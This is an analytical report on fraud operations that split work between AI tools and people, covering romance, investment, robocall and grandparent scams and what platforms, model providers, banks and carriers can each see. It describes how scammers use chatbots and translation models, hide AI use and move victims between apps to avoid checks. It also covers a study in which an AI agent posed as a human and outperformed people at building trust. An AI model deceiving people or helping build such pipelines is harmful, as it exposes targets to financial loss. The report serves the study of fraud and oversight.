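# Deception split between AI and people: why monitoring misses it and what oversight must track

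## What a mixed pipeline is and who can see its parts

A mixed pipeline is a sequence of contacts with one target in which AI or other automation does some steps and people do the others. Organised fraud groups use such pipelines in romance, investment and fake-job scams, and people who run covert influence campaigns divide their work similarly. The steps usually run through several companies. An advertising platform, an AI company and a bank may each handle one piece of the same fraud, and each piece can look ordinary to the company handling it.

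In an invented case, a retired teacher named Ruth sees an advert on a social network for a course on investing. She clicks, and a chatbot asks what she hopes to learn and roughly how much she has saved. After ten minutes it gives her a link to a messaging app, where a real person posing as an adviser takes over. He writes to her every day for two weeks about markets and her grandchildren, then asks her to send £4,000 by bank transfer to open a trading account. She sends it and never hears from him again.

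The case has three stages: contact (the advert and the chatbot's first questions), trust-building (the rest of the chat and the two weeks with the adviser) and extraction (the transfer). *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 145 insiders of scam operations in Southeast Asia, calls them hook, line and sinker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) calls them ping, zing and sting. The two schemes do not match exactly, because the "line" lasts weeks or months, while the "zing" is any attempt to stir strong emotion and can be in the same message as the first contact.

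A handoff is when a target passes from one actor, account, channel or company to another. Ruth is handed off three times, from the advert to the chatbot, from the chatbot to the adviser, and from the adviser's chat to her bank. Only the second handoff moves her from software to a person. The adviser is the closer, the person who takes over a prepared target and obtains the money. Trust-building began before he arrived, so the messaging company that carries his chat doesn't have a complete record of even that one stage.

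Anyone looking for fraud here also has to choose a unit of monitoring, which is what a detector judges at one time. A check on single messages finds nothing wrong with "What would you like to learn?" A check on accounts finds an adviser who writes to a handful of people at a human pace. A check on the whole conversation in the messaging app is more informative because it includes the request for money, but it misses the advert and the chatbot. A check on networks looks for the same web domain or payee account around other targets. The largest unit is the target's whole path, from advert to transfer, and none of the companies in Ruth's case has a record of all of it.

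### Four ways to divide the work

A fully automated scam is the extreme case, and strictly not a mixed pipeline, because software handles contact, trust-building and extraction while people only set it up and collect the money. Gressel and colleagues heard of automated first contact, but of no scam in which AI agents handled all of the trust-building or ran the whole fraud. Insiders named cost as the main barrier, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. Those interviews ended in 2025, and the researchers noted that model prices were already falling, so the finding is weak evidence about the present.

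Ruth's case is a different arrangement, in which automation comes first and a person follows. OpenAI documented a similar real operation, which it named "Date Bait" and traced, very likely, to Cambodia. The operation targeted Indonesian men with paid social media adverts for a fake dating and escort service. The adverts led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent each man to the messaging app Telegram through a tracking link. There, human operators and automation together kept up the conversation until a "mentor" took over and pressed the man for a series of growing payments by bank transfer or digital wallet. OpenAI calls this combination of an automated chatbot and people typing prompts by hand unusual. That could mean that few scams worked this way in early 2026, or that a single AI company could rarely see both halves of one.

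The AI-assisted operator, a person who sends the messages but has AI draft, translate or suggest them, is much better documented. OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) describes a fake-job scam whose operators mostly used ChatGPT to translate. They translated a target's message into Chinese, wrote a reply, and translated the reply into English, Swahili or whichever language the target used. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI from late 2024 onward reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, copying and pasting text. This is a borderline case of a mixed pipeline because the target never passes from a machine to a person, but it counts here because software does one of the steps, the wording. It is also the hardest kind for a messaging company to notice, because a human is operating the account.

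In the fourth arrangement, software does the work and a person steps in only when needed. The clearest recent example is an espionage operation described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A Russian-speaking group used AI-driven workflows to register web domains, send deceptive emails and watch for targets who took the bait, while the human operator, unseen by the targets, intervened mainly to adjust the workflows. In a romance scam, the person would more likely appear to the target, to prove that the lover exists. Gressel and colleagues report that scam workers sometimes use a stand-in for a rare, brief video call, although in those scams other people, with or without AI help, also did the routine chatting.

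One operation can use several of these at once. The mentors in "Date Bait" took over from a chatbot and were also AI-assisted operators, using ChatGPT to write and translate much of what they sent.

### Who sees what

The table covers Ruth's case party by party. It is based on the assumptions that each company looks only at its own records and that the chatbot uses an AI model run by an outside company. That company, the model provider, can see the requests that customers send to the model. With end-to-end encryption, only the devices at the two ends of a chat can read the messages.

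| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising platform | The advert, the advertiser's account and payment details, the linked page, Ruth's click | Her chat with the chatbot, the adviser, the transfer |
| Model provider | The chatbot's instructions and both sides of its chat with Ruth, under the paying customer's account | The advert, Ruth's identity unless she types it, anything the adviser writes without AI, the transfer |
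| Messaging service without end-to-end encryption | The text of the chat, both accounts, the timing of messages | The advert, the chatbot's earlier questions, whether AI drafted the adviser's words, whether Ruth paid |
| Messaging service with end-to-end encryption | Both accounts, the timing and volume of messages, whatever Ruth chooses to report | The text of the chat otherwise, and everything that the unencrypted service also misses |
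| Phone carrier | Ruth's data use, and the number, time and length of any ordinary call or text | What passes inside the apps, which here is nearly everything |
| Bank | The payee's account, the amount, the time, and a customer who approves the payment herself | The advert, both conversations, the reason she believes she is paying |
| Ruth | The advert, every message and the payment details, in order | Whether a person or a program is writing, how many other targets there are, where the money goes next |

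Advertising platforms already act on their part of the pipeline on a large scale. Meta (2026) reports that it removed over 159 million scam adverts in 2025, but this count does not show whether each advert led to a chatbot, a human closer or a fake shop.

The model provider's view is the most uneven. In "Wrong Number", the first text message came from ChatGPT, and OpenAI could match it to an account partly because the scammers happened to send it to one of the company's own investigators. The follow-up messages on WhatsApp did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025), which covers another fake-job operation, acknowledges that the company cannot verify what happens outside its own tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some operators use different AI models at different points in their work, so the AI's part of an operation may be split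 among several providers, each seeing only its own share.

A provider sometimes sees far more than the table suggests. The people behind "Date Bait" also had ChatGPT write daily reports that listed each target, the staff assigned to him and an estimate of how much a final demand might bring in. From these inputs, OpenAI could infer that the operation was in touch with perhaps hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, though it could not verify either figure. If a similar group kept its accounts in a spreadsheet, the provider would see only the flirtatious messages and translations.

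Providers also hear from the people scammers target. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that people use ChatGPT to help them identify and avoid scams millions of times a month. If Ruth had pasted the adviser's messages into her own chatbot and asked whether to trust him, the chatbot's provider would have had evidence that the messaging company could not read.

When messages are encrypted, companies rely on information about accounts and behaviour. Meta's *Our Policies Against Scams and Fraud* says that WhatsApp lets users block and report scams, and uses machine learning to detect fake accounts, fraudulent activity and bulk messaging. Meta says that it and WhatsApp receive only anonymous totals from the app's Scam Alert feature, with random noise added so that the totals reveal nothing about any one user. These methods suit an account that sends the same greeting to thousands of strangers.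 Ruth's adviser writes to a few people by hand, so the companies have much less evidence to work from unless Ruth reports him.

The phone carrier's row has little in it because this fraud runs inside apps. The carrier would see more of a scam that opened with a text message or a call. Ruth is the only honest party who sees the whole sequence, but she is also the person under the adviser's influence. The scam's managers see the whole sequence too. The daily reports in "Date Bait" were a crude version of a case record, which tracks one target through every handoff and lists who or what acted at each step.

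### Intent and effect

Some companies see this fragmentation as deliberate concealment, but there is better evidence for more ordinary motives. Meta has said that scammers often move victims across several platforms to keep technology companies from learning the full extent of an operation, The Spokesman-Review reported, though Meta itself sees only one part of the path.

Scam operations have reasons to mix people and AI whether or not anyone is monitoring them. One is cost, because managers who find forced labour cheaper than software have a reason to keep people in the pipeline. Another is language. The "Date Bait" operators needed ChatGPT even to pass messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. A third is skill. Gressel and colleagues found that low-level workers, 87% of the staff in one division they mapped, handled contact and trust-building and then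 had to pass the target to senior specialists, because a clumsy request for money could waste weeks of work. "Date Bait" was also organised like a sales business, with departments called "Lead Generation" and "Reception Team". OpenAI found that all the scam operations it banned in 2025 used AI mainly for scale and efficiency, and that most of the activity fitted AI into existing methods.

Scammers still care about detection. The same OpenAI investigation found operators who asked how to get around social media platforms' restrictions and others who tried to disguise their use of AI. These are signs of intent to evade, but they concern how operators present themselves, not why they divide the work. The motive for moving a conversation to an encrypted app is harder to determine. Gressel and colleagues describe scammers who propose the move in the name of privacy, and note that it begins to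 isolate the target and takes the conversation out of reach of the first platform's safeguards. Both results are useful to a scammer, so the move alone does not show which one he wanted.

A fair test is whether the division would survive if nobody were watching. The handover to a skilled closer almost certainly would, but it is less clear whether the change of app would.

A bank that sees only a transfer has the same information whether the scammers split the work to save money or to avoid detection. Their intent matters in other ways, such as what a prosecutor can prove and how the group will react when companies begin to compare records. A group that splits its work to avoid detection will look for a new gap in monitoring, while one that does so to save money may carry on as before for some time.

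### What the complaint figures can show

The best-known figures on scale come from the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893,346,472. These were about 2% of its 1,008,597 complaints and 4% of the $20.877 billion in total losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and romance and similar confidence scams for $19 million. The FBI published the report on April 6, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, and Huffman (2026) was still citing its figures on December 1 in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*.

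These numbers cannot show how many cases were mixed, partly because the FBI marks a complaint "AI Related" if the information in it contains a reference to artificial intelligence. An otherwise human scam qualifies if it used a faked celebrity video. By the wording of the definition, a complaint about shares in a nonexistent AI company would also qualify, even if the scammers never used AI.

Many cases that did involve AI are also not reported as such. Ruth might remember the chatbot and mention it, but the target of an AI-assisted operator has no sign of AI to report, because the messages came from a person's account and read as if a person wrote them. The FBI notes that investment losses with a reported link to AI are a small part of the more than $8 billion in total investment losses, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That may be so, but the gap would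 also appear if most investment scams used no AI, and we cannot tell from the complaints which explanation is right.

The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, such as "Investment" or "Extortion". Neither the type nor the AI label shows which stages involved software, which involved a person, or when the target was passed from one to the other. The listed types account for only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints, about six in ten, so even this coarse breakdown is incomplete. Because the errors run in both directions, the number of mixed cases could be higher or lower than 22,364.

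## Call-center fraud: automated calls, openers and closers

Regulators' orders, indictments and leaked company files sometimes show who did which part of a fraud. The records below cover phone operations that mostly began before generative AI was widely used. Their managers had already separated the cheap work of reaching people from the skilled work of getting their money, so AI could take on individual tasks within an existing division of labor.

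### Recorded calls that lead to a live seller

In a key-press robocall, software dials a number and plays a recorded message that asks the listener to press a key. Most people hang up. The few who press the key reach a person, so the operation pays for human labour only on calls where the listener has shown interest.

In 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) described one car-warranty campaign as the largest robocall scheme it had ever investigated. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2023) covers the first three months of 2021, when a group of ten linked companies made about 5.19 billion recorded calls to 550 million phones. Listeners heard that this was a final courtesy call about their car's extended warranty and that they could press 1 for a "warranty specialist". Those who pressed 1 waited ten seconds for a live operator, who confirmed that they wanted a warranty and asked about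 the car. The operator then transferred the call to a sales agent at another company, who tried to sell them a vehicle service contract.

The sellers paid the calling companies a commission for these leads. One contract counted a lead as billable only if the call with an interested person lasted longer than a set time, which gave the callers a reason to keep people on the line whether or not they bought anything.

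Nearly everything in the recording was false. Neither the callers nor the sellers could extend an existing warranty, and pressing 2 to leave the call list did nothing. The FCC concluded that the callers intended to defraud people, but its case was about the calls, and the sellers faced no liability in it. We therefore know a lot about how the operation reached people but very little about how it got money from them, including how many bought a contract and whether any contract ever paid for a repair.

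The penalty was $299,997,000, or $9,000 for each of 33,333 calls in a sample that the FCC checked. More than a third of those calls had gone to numbers on the national Do Not Call list. The companies had neither paid nor replied when the FCC made the fine final. Court orders had already barred two of the main organisers from telemarketing, Roy Cox since 2013 and Aaron Jones since 2017.

Pressure on phone companies seems to have done more. In July 2022 the FCC ordered US carriers to act against the group's traffic. Robokiller, a call-monitoring company, recorded car-warranty robocalls falling from nearly a billion in June to under seven million three months later. Ohio also sued many of the same people that July, so the order may not explain the whole drop.

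The phone companies had the best view of this operation, even without listening to any calls. One provider's live statistics showed more than 15,000 calls from the group in progress at once. The calls displayed over a million different caller IDs, which the group chose to match the area code of the person it was calling. Phone providers had sold the group numbers in bulk. Investigators could also trace calls back through each carrier to their origin abroad.

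A bank saw routine-looking transactions, such as a $120,000 payment from one telecom company to another. The FCC traced the money using records from at least three large banks, so no single bank could easily have done it. Online platforms had no visible part in the scheme.

### A person who plays recordings

In a soundboard call, a live agent listens to whoever answers and responds by playing recorded clips, but can break in with their own voice if no clip fits. *Soundboard Association v. U.S. Federal Trade Commission* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2017) gives the example of a consumer who asks how to buy a product. The agent plays a clip first and speaks only if the clip doesn't answer the question, so some listeners never find out that a person is on the line.

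In 2009 staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accepted that these calls were not robocalls, because a live agent controlled what the listener heard. They changed their minds in 2016 because consumers reported getting replies that did not fit what they had said, even when they asked for a live agent, and because the agency learned that agents were often running several calls at once. An agent running several calls may be doing little more than keeping the recordings going, but would still count as a person on the line, just like an agent who has only one call and can listen properly.

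Some companies used soundboards to start calls that live telemarketers then took over. In a complaint against Yodel Technologies, a Florida company, the FTC alleged that the defendants made over 1.4 billion calls between January 2018 and May 2021, using soundboards in all or a substantial share of them. The recorded questions kept people from hanging up until Yodel could transfer them to a client's live telemarketer. The products included cruises, medical devices and, again, car warranties, according to the FTC's summary of the case. Consumers filed more than 100,000 complaints, or only about one for every 14,000 calls.

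A carrier could have spotted Yodel by volume alone, since it made over two and a half million calls on some days. Identifying the kind of call would have been harder. Very short calls are a sign of robocalling, but a soundboard can keep someone in conversation for minutes, and a carrier cannot tell from its call records whether the voice was live.

### Openers and closers in the grandparent scam

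The grandparent scam can work with human callers alone, as federal prosecutors describe in the IRS's *25 Canadian nationals charged in Vermont* (2025). One caller pretends to be a grandchild who has been arrested after a car crash and needs bail, and another pretends to be the grandchild's lawyer. They often tell the victim that a gag order bars her from telling anyone about the arrest. This is probably the most important part of the story, because one call to the real grandchild would end the fraud. Someone posing as a bail bondsman then collects the cash from her home, and others move it to Canada, sometimes through cryptocurrency. Prosecutors say the scheme took more than $21 million from elderly people in Vermont and over 40 other states between the summer of 2021 and June 2024.

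The words "opener" and "closer" come from a separate case in Massachusetts. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Thirteen individuals charged operating transnational elder fraud scheme*, prosecutors allege that openers followed a script when impersonating grandchildren, and that staff kept a running scoreboard of which openers and closers had brought in money. The Vermont callers seem to have divided the job the same way, with the grandchild as opener and the lawyer as closer. A third person collected the cash and may never have spoken to the victim on the phone.

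Police say the head of the network gave each group of callers, or "cell", a daily list of possible victims with their names, ages, addresses, phone numbers and incomes, according to CBC News' *Grandparent scams steal millions from seniors*. An earlier Montreal network, which police broke up in March 2021, allegedly called different US states each day because its members thought this made them harder to track down. The split between grandchild and lawyer has a simpler explanation than evading police, since the story needs both characters.

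Investigators had a physical trail to follow because somebody had to collect the cash in person. Prosecutors had charged nine other people before they charged the 25 Canadians, and seven of those nine lived in the United States. This order suggests the investigation moved from the United States to the call centers, although prosecutors do not say so outright. On June 4, 2024, Canadian police searched several call centers around Montreal and found many of the accused on the phone to elderly people in Virginia. A grand jury indicted the 25 in February 2025, and police arrested all but two of them on March 4. Prosecutors also charged the five alleged managers with conspiring to launder money.

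Some of these allegations have since led to convictions. In 2025 the Vermont news site VTDigger reported that the court had sentenced about half a dozen defendants, including a Florida man who had admitted conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Jimmy Ylimaki, one of the two who avoided arrest in March 2025, later pleaded guilty, as Lapierre reported in *Montreal grandparent scammer who fled to Central America pleads guilty* (2026). Canadian police arrested seven more people in May 2026, according to the IRS's *Seven additional Canadian nationals charged* (2026), but prosecutors stressed that the charges against them were only allegations.

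A carrier might have noticed a cluster of Canadian lines calling one stranger after another in a single US state, but it could not easily have known that the people being called were all elderly. The victim's bank saw a customer withdraw a large sum in cash, which is legal and has many innocent explanations. A teller who asked about the withdrawal may have been the last outsider with a chance to stop the fraud, but the supposed gag order gave the victim a reason not to answer honestly. No social network or messaging service appears in the prosecutors' account.

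### Investment call centers and the trade in leads

The most elaborate division of work is documented in Scam Empire, a 2025 investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, and its partners. Scam Empire draws on a leak from two groups of call centers, one in Georgia and the other with offices in Israel and several European countries. By its own records, the Georgian group took in $35.3 million from more than 6,000 people between May 2022 and February 2025. The Israeli-European group took in $240 million from over 26,000 people between January 2021 and December 2024.

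The main article, which the European Press Prize republished as *Scam empire*, follows Annika Gustafson, a retired journalist in northern Sweden who needed money for dental work. In October 2023 she responded to a Facebook advert that looked like a news story about a television host, and entered her contact details in a form. The marketing company behind the advert sold her details to the Georgian call center as a "lead". A junior agent on the "conversion" team phoned and talked her into a first payment of about $250. Minutes later "Anthony Adams" contacted her. He was an agent on the "retention" team, whose job was to get as much of her remaining money as he could. He flattered her, congratulated her on fake profits and helped her borrow around €9,000. Within five months she had lost all her savings.

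The work divides at the first deposit because of what new clients cost. *THE HUNT*, an analysis of the leak by the digital forensics group Qurium, reports that marketers in the Israeli-European network received $1,000 for each person who deposited $250. Only about one in 14 people who signed up made that deposit. The network was $750 down on each new client before it had paid its own staff, and it could recover the money only if a more skilled agent kept the client paying. Qurium gives an expected average of at least $14,000 per victim. The totals in the leak imply less, roughly $9,200 in that network and $5,700 in the Georgian one, but either amount would cover the $1,000 fee several times over.

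Call centers paid marketers well for victims' details. The Financial Mirror traced one victim's details to a marketing company in Sofia, which received at least €1,000 for them. A single call center paid the company €250,000 in the first nine months of 2023. Another marketer made over €800,000. Qurium (2025) found in the leaked files that a member of the network's finance staff approved each conversion after the victim made a first deposit, then arranged the marketer's payment.

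Investigators disagree about whether the marketers knew whom they were supplying. OCCRP's reporters found no evidence that they did, but list red flags such as unlicensed platforms and unusually high fees. Qurium argues that the marketers knew, and points to the fake celebrity endorsements, the payments in cryptocurrency and the use of services that hid the adverts' true content from the general public. This is good evidence that whoever made the adverts knew they were false, but weaker evidence that they knew what happened on the calls. The marketers also had a strong reason not to ask, because they sold contact details for $1,000 each.

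Inside the call center, the conversion agent passed written notes on the target to the retention agent. Qurium's *THE MILKING* reproduces a conversion agent's notes on a 63-year-old Canadian who was single, had no trading experience, owned a company, had an income above 150,000 Canadian dollars, was impressed by an Elon Musk trading scheme and expected a call from a financial adviser that day. The retention agent could start with all of this information. Like the daily reports in "Date Bait", the notes are in effect a case record that the scammers kept for their own use.

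New retention agents also worked with a "whisperer", a senior colleague who listened to the call, watched the screen and told them what to say. The agents repeated this word for word, so the victim heard only one of the two people involved. An operator who pastes in a chatbot's replies does much the same thing, with software in place of the senior colleague.

When a victim resisted, managers brought in another person. This might be a young woman to charm a reluctant man, or a harsher agent from the "finance department" to tell the victim to borrow from friends or sell property. Some victims later heard from a "recovery department", whose staff posed as regulators or lawyers and offered to get the lost money back for another payment. Qurium thinks this last step rarely worked, because by then victims had no money left and were warier.

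### What the companies around the call centers could see

Facebook carried adverts with fake news stories and celebrity endorsements, which are suspicious even to someone who doesn't know about the phone calls. *Scam empire*, by the British consumer group Which?, cites official bank data showing that more than half of the bank-transfer scams recorded in 2023 began on Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp. Connecting an advert to a call center was harder, because marketers used generic names such as Bitcoin 360 AI and the agents then said they were from Golden Currencies or some other brand.

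Farran and Lozovsky (2025) found in *These 81 Investment Platforms Were Part of a Scam Network* that the Israeli-European group ran 81 brands on the same internal spreadsheets and sent the proceeds through the same shell companies. After a regulator issued a warning about a brand, deposits to it typically dwindled and another brand took over. A bank that watched the shell companies would therefore have had something more stable to track than a regulator that watched brand names.

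Internet phone companies saw a different part of the fraud. Qurium's *VoIP Providers serving the Scam Empire* identifies five that served both groups, and Qurium says that such providers know where the calls really come from. But they would not have known that a man in Tbilisi was telling a Swedish pensioner he worked in Britain, unless they had listened in. The maker of AnyDesk, a program that let "Adams" watch Gustafson's screen, told reporters that the program shows a warning on first connections from suspicious accounts and makes the user type a confirmation, but that scammers often coach victims through such measures.

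Gustafson's largest payment shows that it may help little when only one company is suspicious. She tried to send the money through Wise, an online payments company, which stopped the transfer. "Adams" then told her to wire it from her own bank to a little-known cryptocurrency exchange, and rehearsed with her how to deny, if the bank asked, that anyone was helping her. The bank apparently did not ask, and presumably did not know that a similar payment had just failed elsewhere. The exchange handled nearly $350,000 from at least 40 clients of the Georgian call center, and told reporters that it does not know where customers' money goes after a transaction.

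### What AI has changed by 2026

The phone cases above contain very little proven use of AI. The Vermont prosecutors' announcements describe callers who pretended to be grandchildren but do not mention cloned voices. The FCC found that the car-warranty group paid for custom "voice-prompted software" to answer people who called back, but the invoices date from 2020, and the FCC does not explain whether the software did more than follow a fixed menu. In the Scam Empire leak, which is evidence from journalists and not from a court, the computer of "Anthony Adams" held a forged British passport with an AI-generated picture. Qurium found that retention agents used forged passports to reassure victims, with pictures from AI tools or the internet.

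Court records also lag the fraud by years. The Vermont calls stopped in June 2024 and a guilty plea was still news in October 2026, so the absence of AI from that case is almost no evidence of what callers use today.

The boldest claims about 2026 come from Human Security, a company that sells protection against bots and online fraud. *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company bought a ready-made phone farm kit and took it apart. A phone farm is a collection of phones, physical or rented in the cloud, that one operator controls with software. Human Security estimated that $2,790 a month could equip a scam outfit, and described an AI layer that writes automation scripts and manages conversations with targets. The company says "a subscription and a prompt" replace a compound full of forced workers, because one bot can sustain hundreds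 of conversations at once.

Taking the kit apart gives good evidence that it exists and is cheap, but does not show who has used it, how much they have stolen, or whether the compounds are emptying.

The older cases are a useful guide to where the new tools would fit. A voice agent, which is software that listens, composes a reply and speaks it, could replace a soundboard agent. Many of the complaints about soundboards were that the replies did not fit the conversation, and language models are good at producing replies that do. A voice agent could also do the work of the operator who asked about the listener's car, or of a conversion agent who follows a script. The savings might be smaller than they look, because cheaper callers would not reduce the $1,000 that a network pays a marketer for each new client. But a voice agent does not get tired, so it might convert more than one sign-up in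 14.

Cloned voices, which are synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, would suit the opener in a grandparent scam, but they require a recording of the right grandchild. It's also unclear how much they would add, since one such fraud allegedly took $21 million and prosecutors didn't mention a cloned voice. Accent tools, which alter a speaker's accent during the call, and live spoken translation would probably matter more to the investment call centers, which had a separate desk for each language. Gustafson noticed her adviser's accent and asked whether he was really from Britain, and he told her he was born in Toulouse. Scammers already have their written messages translated, and translating their speech too would remove one of the few clues a target has.

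Such tools would also change which companies could notice a fraud. Carriers look for enormous call volumes, and a phone farm could spread its calls across many numbers that each look ordinary. Usually no outside company has a transcript of a phone call between two people, but a rented voice agent would pass both sides of the conversation through an AI company's systems. That company could examine the whole pitch, unless the scammers run the model on their own machines.

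## Romance and investment scams: AI-assisted chat and human closers

Romance-baiting scams divide the work much as the investment call centers do, but they run on text messages and take longer. A worker posing as a friend or lover writes to the target for weeks or months, and then a more senior colleague steers the target into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. These scams were first called "pig butchering", a name many researchers avoid because it compares victims to livestock. Most of the work is typing, so a language model could in principle do it. The best evidence on whether one already does comes from people who worked inside scam compounds in Southeast Asia.

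### Inside one division

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, and also spoke to five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found the insiders through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, so the interviews cover the ordinary chat work more fully than the work of the senior staff who take the money.

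The researchers also mapped one division in Myanmar, using floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched and staffing figures that its personnel department confirmed. Roughly 260 of its 300 or so staff (87%) worked on contact and trust-building. The remaining 40 or so handled extraction, strategy, money laundering and technical systems, so only some of them were closers. The paper's abstract applies the 87% to scam labour in general, but the figure comes from this division alone, and others may have had a different balance.

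Much of the early work was deciding which targets to pursue. A Malaysian survivor said that workers had to learn a target's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations, and that the team then decided whether to continue. They dropped people who had little money, seldom replied or kept voicing doubts. Another survivor played a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry. The survivor's managers had chosen that business because most men would not ask much about it, and it made the character seem not to need their money.

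Insiders consistently said in interviews that workers had to pass a target to senior staff once the target trusted them. These closers put the target on a fake trading platform, showed early profits and often allowed a small real withdrawal, then pressed for larger sums. If the target tried to withdraw more, the closers invented fees or froze the account. In the call centers, the target heard a new voice and a new name when the closer took over. In these chat scams, several workers often share one persona, so the person typing can change while the account, photograph and name stay the same. A messaging company that checks accounts would see no obvious handoff.

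### What the workers used AI for

More than three-quarters of the 34 insiders who discussed AI, all of them ChatGPT users, described using language models to polish the tone of a message, translate it, and draft a reply from the pasted chat history. Face-swapped video calls were equally common. Fewer than 35% described attempts at automation, such as opening messages written by a model or one worker using AI to answer several targets at once. None described software that handled all of the trust-building.

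Managers gave strict orders to avoid Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government. As a result, their traffic went to an American company instead.

OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a group, apparently in Cambodia, that mostly used ChatGPT to translate chats between Chinese and Japanese or English. The messages ranged from small talk about golf to pleas to transfer money into a trading app, so OpenAI had text from all three stages of the scam. Many of the conversations failed, and some ended with the target calling it a scam. Others mentioned transactions of thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not see whether anyone had paid.

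Specialist software has since put the model in the worker's chat window. In *Deceptive by Design*, Di Girolamo (2026) of C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates organised crime and conflict, worked with the Associated Press to examine two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used. One product, KT Smart Translation, covers more than 100 languages and includes a chatbot that helps a worker sound like a member of a chosen profession. Another, SCRM Champion, gathered chats from 15 platforms on one dashboard and suggested replies. It also let workers track targets and pass them to colleagues, and a job advert for an engineer to build it listed a way to check whether a colleague had already spoken to a target as a requirement. A third program used AI to write reports on the workers themselves.

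The company behind the last two products shut down in December 2025. Di Girolamo relied heavily on its adverts, job postings and code, which are better evidence of what the tools could do than of how often people used each feature.

One worker's records show the pace such tools allow. Traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil to a compound in Myanmar, where he posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman named Ella while supervisors with electric batons walked between the desks. He told the Associated Press that he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift and had four days to make each one fall in love, according to DVB's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026). Records he smuggled out show that he targeted some 50,000 people in a month, or more than 1,600 a day, so most of them can't have received much more than an opening message.

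### Can software build the trust by itself?

Gressel and colleagues tested this in early 2025. They recruited volunteers from around a university in India for what they called a study of how people form relationships online. Thirty-two people started, and 22 remained after ten withdrew for reasons the researchers say were unrelated to the study. Each participant texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to converse, but participants believed both were people. Both partners followed a plan based on real scam playbooks but kept the conversation platonic.

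At the end of the week, participants rated each partner on three standard questionnaires about trust and connection. The AI averaged 3.78 out of 5 and the person averaged 3.31, according to *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026). If people trusted both equally, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about seven times in 1,000 (p = 0.007). The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust and weaker on reliability (p = 0.076), where chance is a more plausible explanation.

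On the last day, each partner also asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 participants, 46% (about ten) agreed when the AI asked and 18% (four) when the person did. The paper calls this difference significant but gives no p-value for it. Everyone received both requests, so the strength of the result depends on how many people agreed to both. An exact test for paired answers gives a p-value of about 0.03 if all four who agreed when the person asked also agreed when the AI did, and about 0.18 if none of them did. The evidence for the trust result is therefore stronger than the evidence for the more striking compliance result.

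The two requests also differed. The person recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity app and, Greenberg reports, described it as a program it had coded. People might well try a friend's own app as a favour when they would ignore a game. The researchers used two apps so that participants would not notice the same request twice. They could have swapped the apps for half of the participants to show how much of the gap came from the app.

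The human partners were amateurs from the university with six hours of training. (Greenberg describes the human partner as an expert in romance scams, which doesn't match the paper.) Real scam workers have months of practice, and their managers may beat them if they miss a quota. The researchers accept that a real syndicate would probably do better than the amateurs did, so the AI's lead over a practised scammer could be smaller or vanish.

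A worker with 100 open chats cannot give any one target much attention, but software easily can. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and one of them called the AI's company "almost addictive".

Nobody in the trial risked any money, and installing an app is a small favour compared with handing over savings. The daily 15 minutes also removed one of a scammer's main problems, that most strangers stop replying. A week is short for a scam that can last months, although it is longer than Koorimannil had. The trial makes it likely that a 2025 model could handle the middle of a romance scam at least as well as a briefly trained person, and models have improved since. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model could find targets or take their money.

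### The price of a forced worker

If software can do the chatting, the compounds must have some reason to keep using people. The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed pointed to the cost of API access, the fees a model provider charges when software sends it requests directly. The price of a given level of performance has fallen steeply since then, so this explanation is weaker now.

However, compounds pay forced workers little or nothing, and some also collect a ransom when they let a worker go, so the ransom can exceed what the worker costs. Cheaper models reduce the software bill but don't replace this income. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told Greenberg that the income may be why the gangs "don't yet feel forced to automate".

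A comparison with wages leaves out the other costs of running a compound, such as housing, feeding and guarding the workers. In The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* (2026), Neal Jetton, who leads Interpol's work on cybercrime, adds the trouble of moving people across borders and bribing officials. The relevant comparison is between the cost of an entire compound and the cost of a small technical team and its software. An operator who already owns a compound would see this comparison differently from one starting out, because much of the money is already spent.

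The closest thing to a worked calculation is for phone calls. In a July 2026 paper, summarised in SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026), Fred Heiding of Harvard Kennedy School and colleagues compared human and AI callers. They assumed that a caller makes twelve five-minute attempts an hour, that 0.6% of the people persuaded pay, and that each payer loses $450. On those assumptions, an operation loses about $27 an hour on a human caller paid the average American wage of $34.55 an hour. Some AI voice models also lost money, while others made a profit.

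That result depends on the wage. If a caller paid $34.55 an hour produces a loss of $27, the caller brings in about $7.50 an hour, so a forced worker who costs less than that is also profitable on the same assumptions. The calculation is good evidence that AI lets a lone fraudster run calls that would lose money with paid American staff, but not that a compound would save money by switching to AI.

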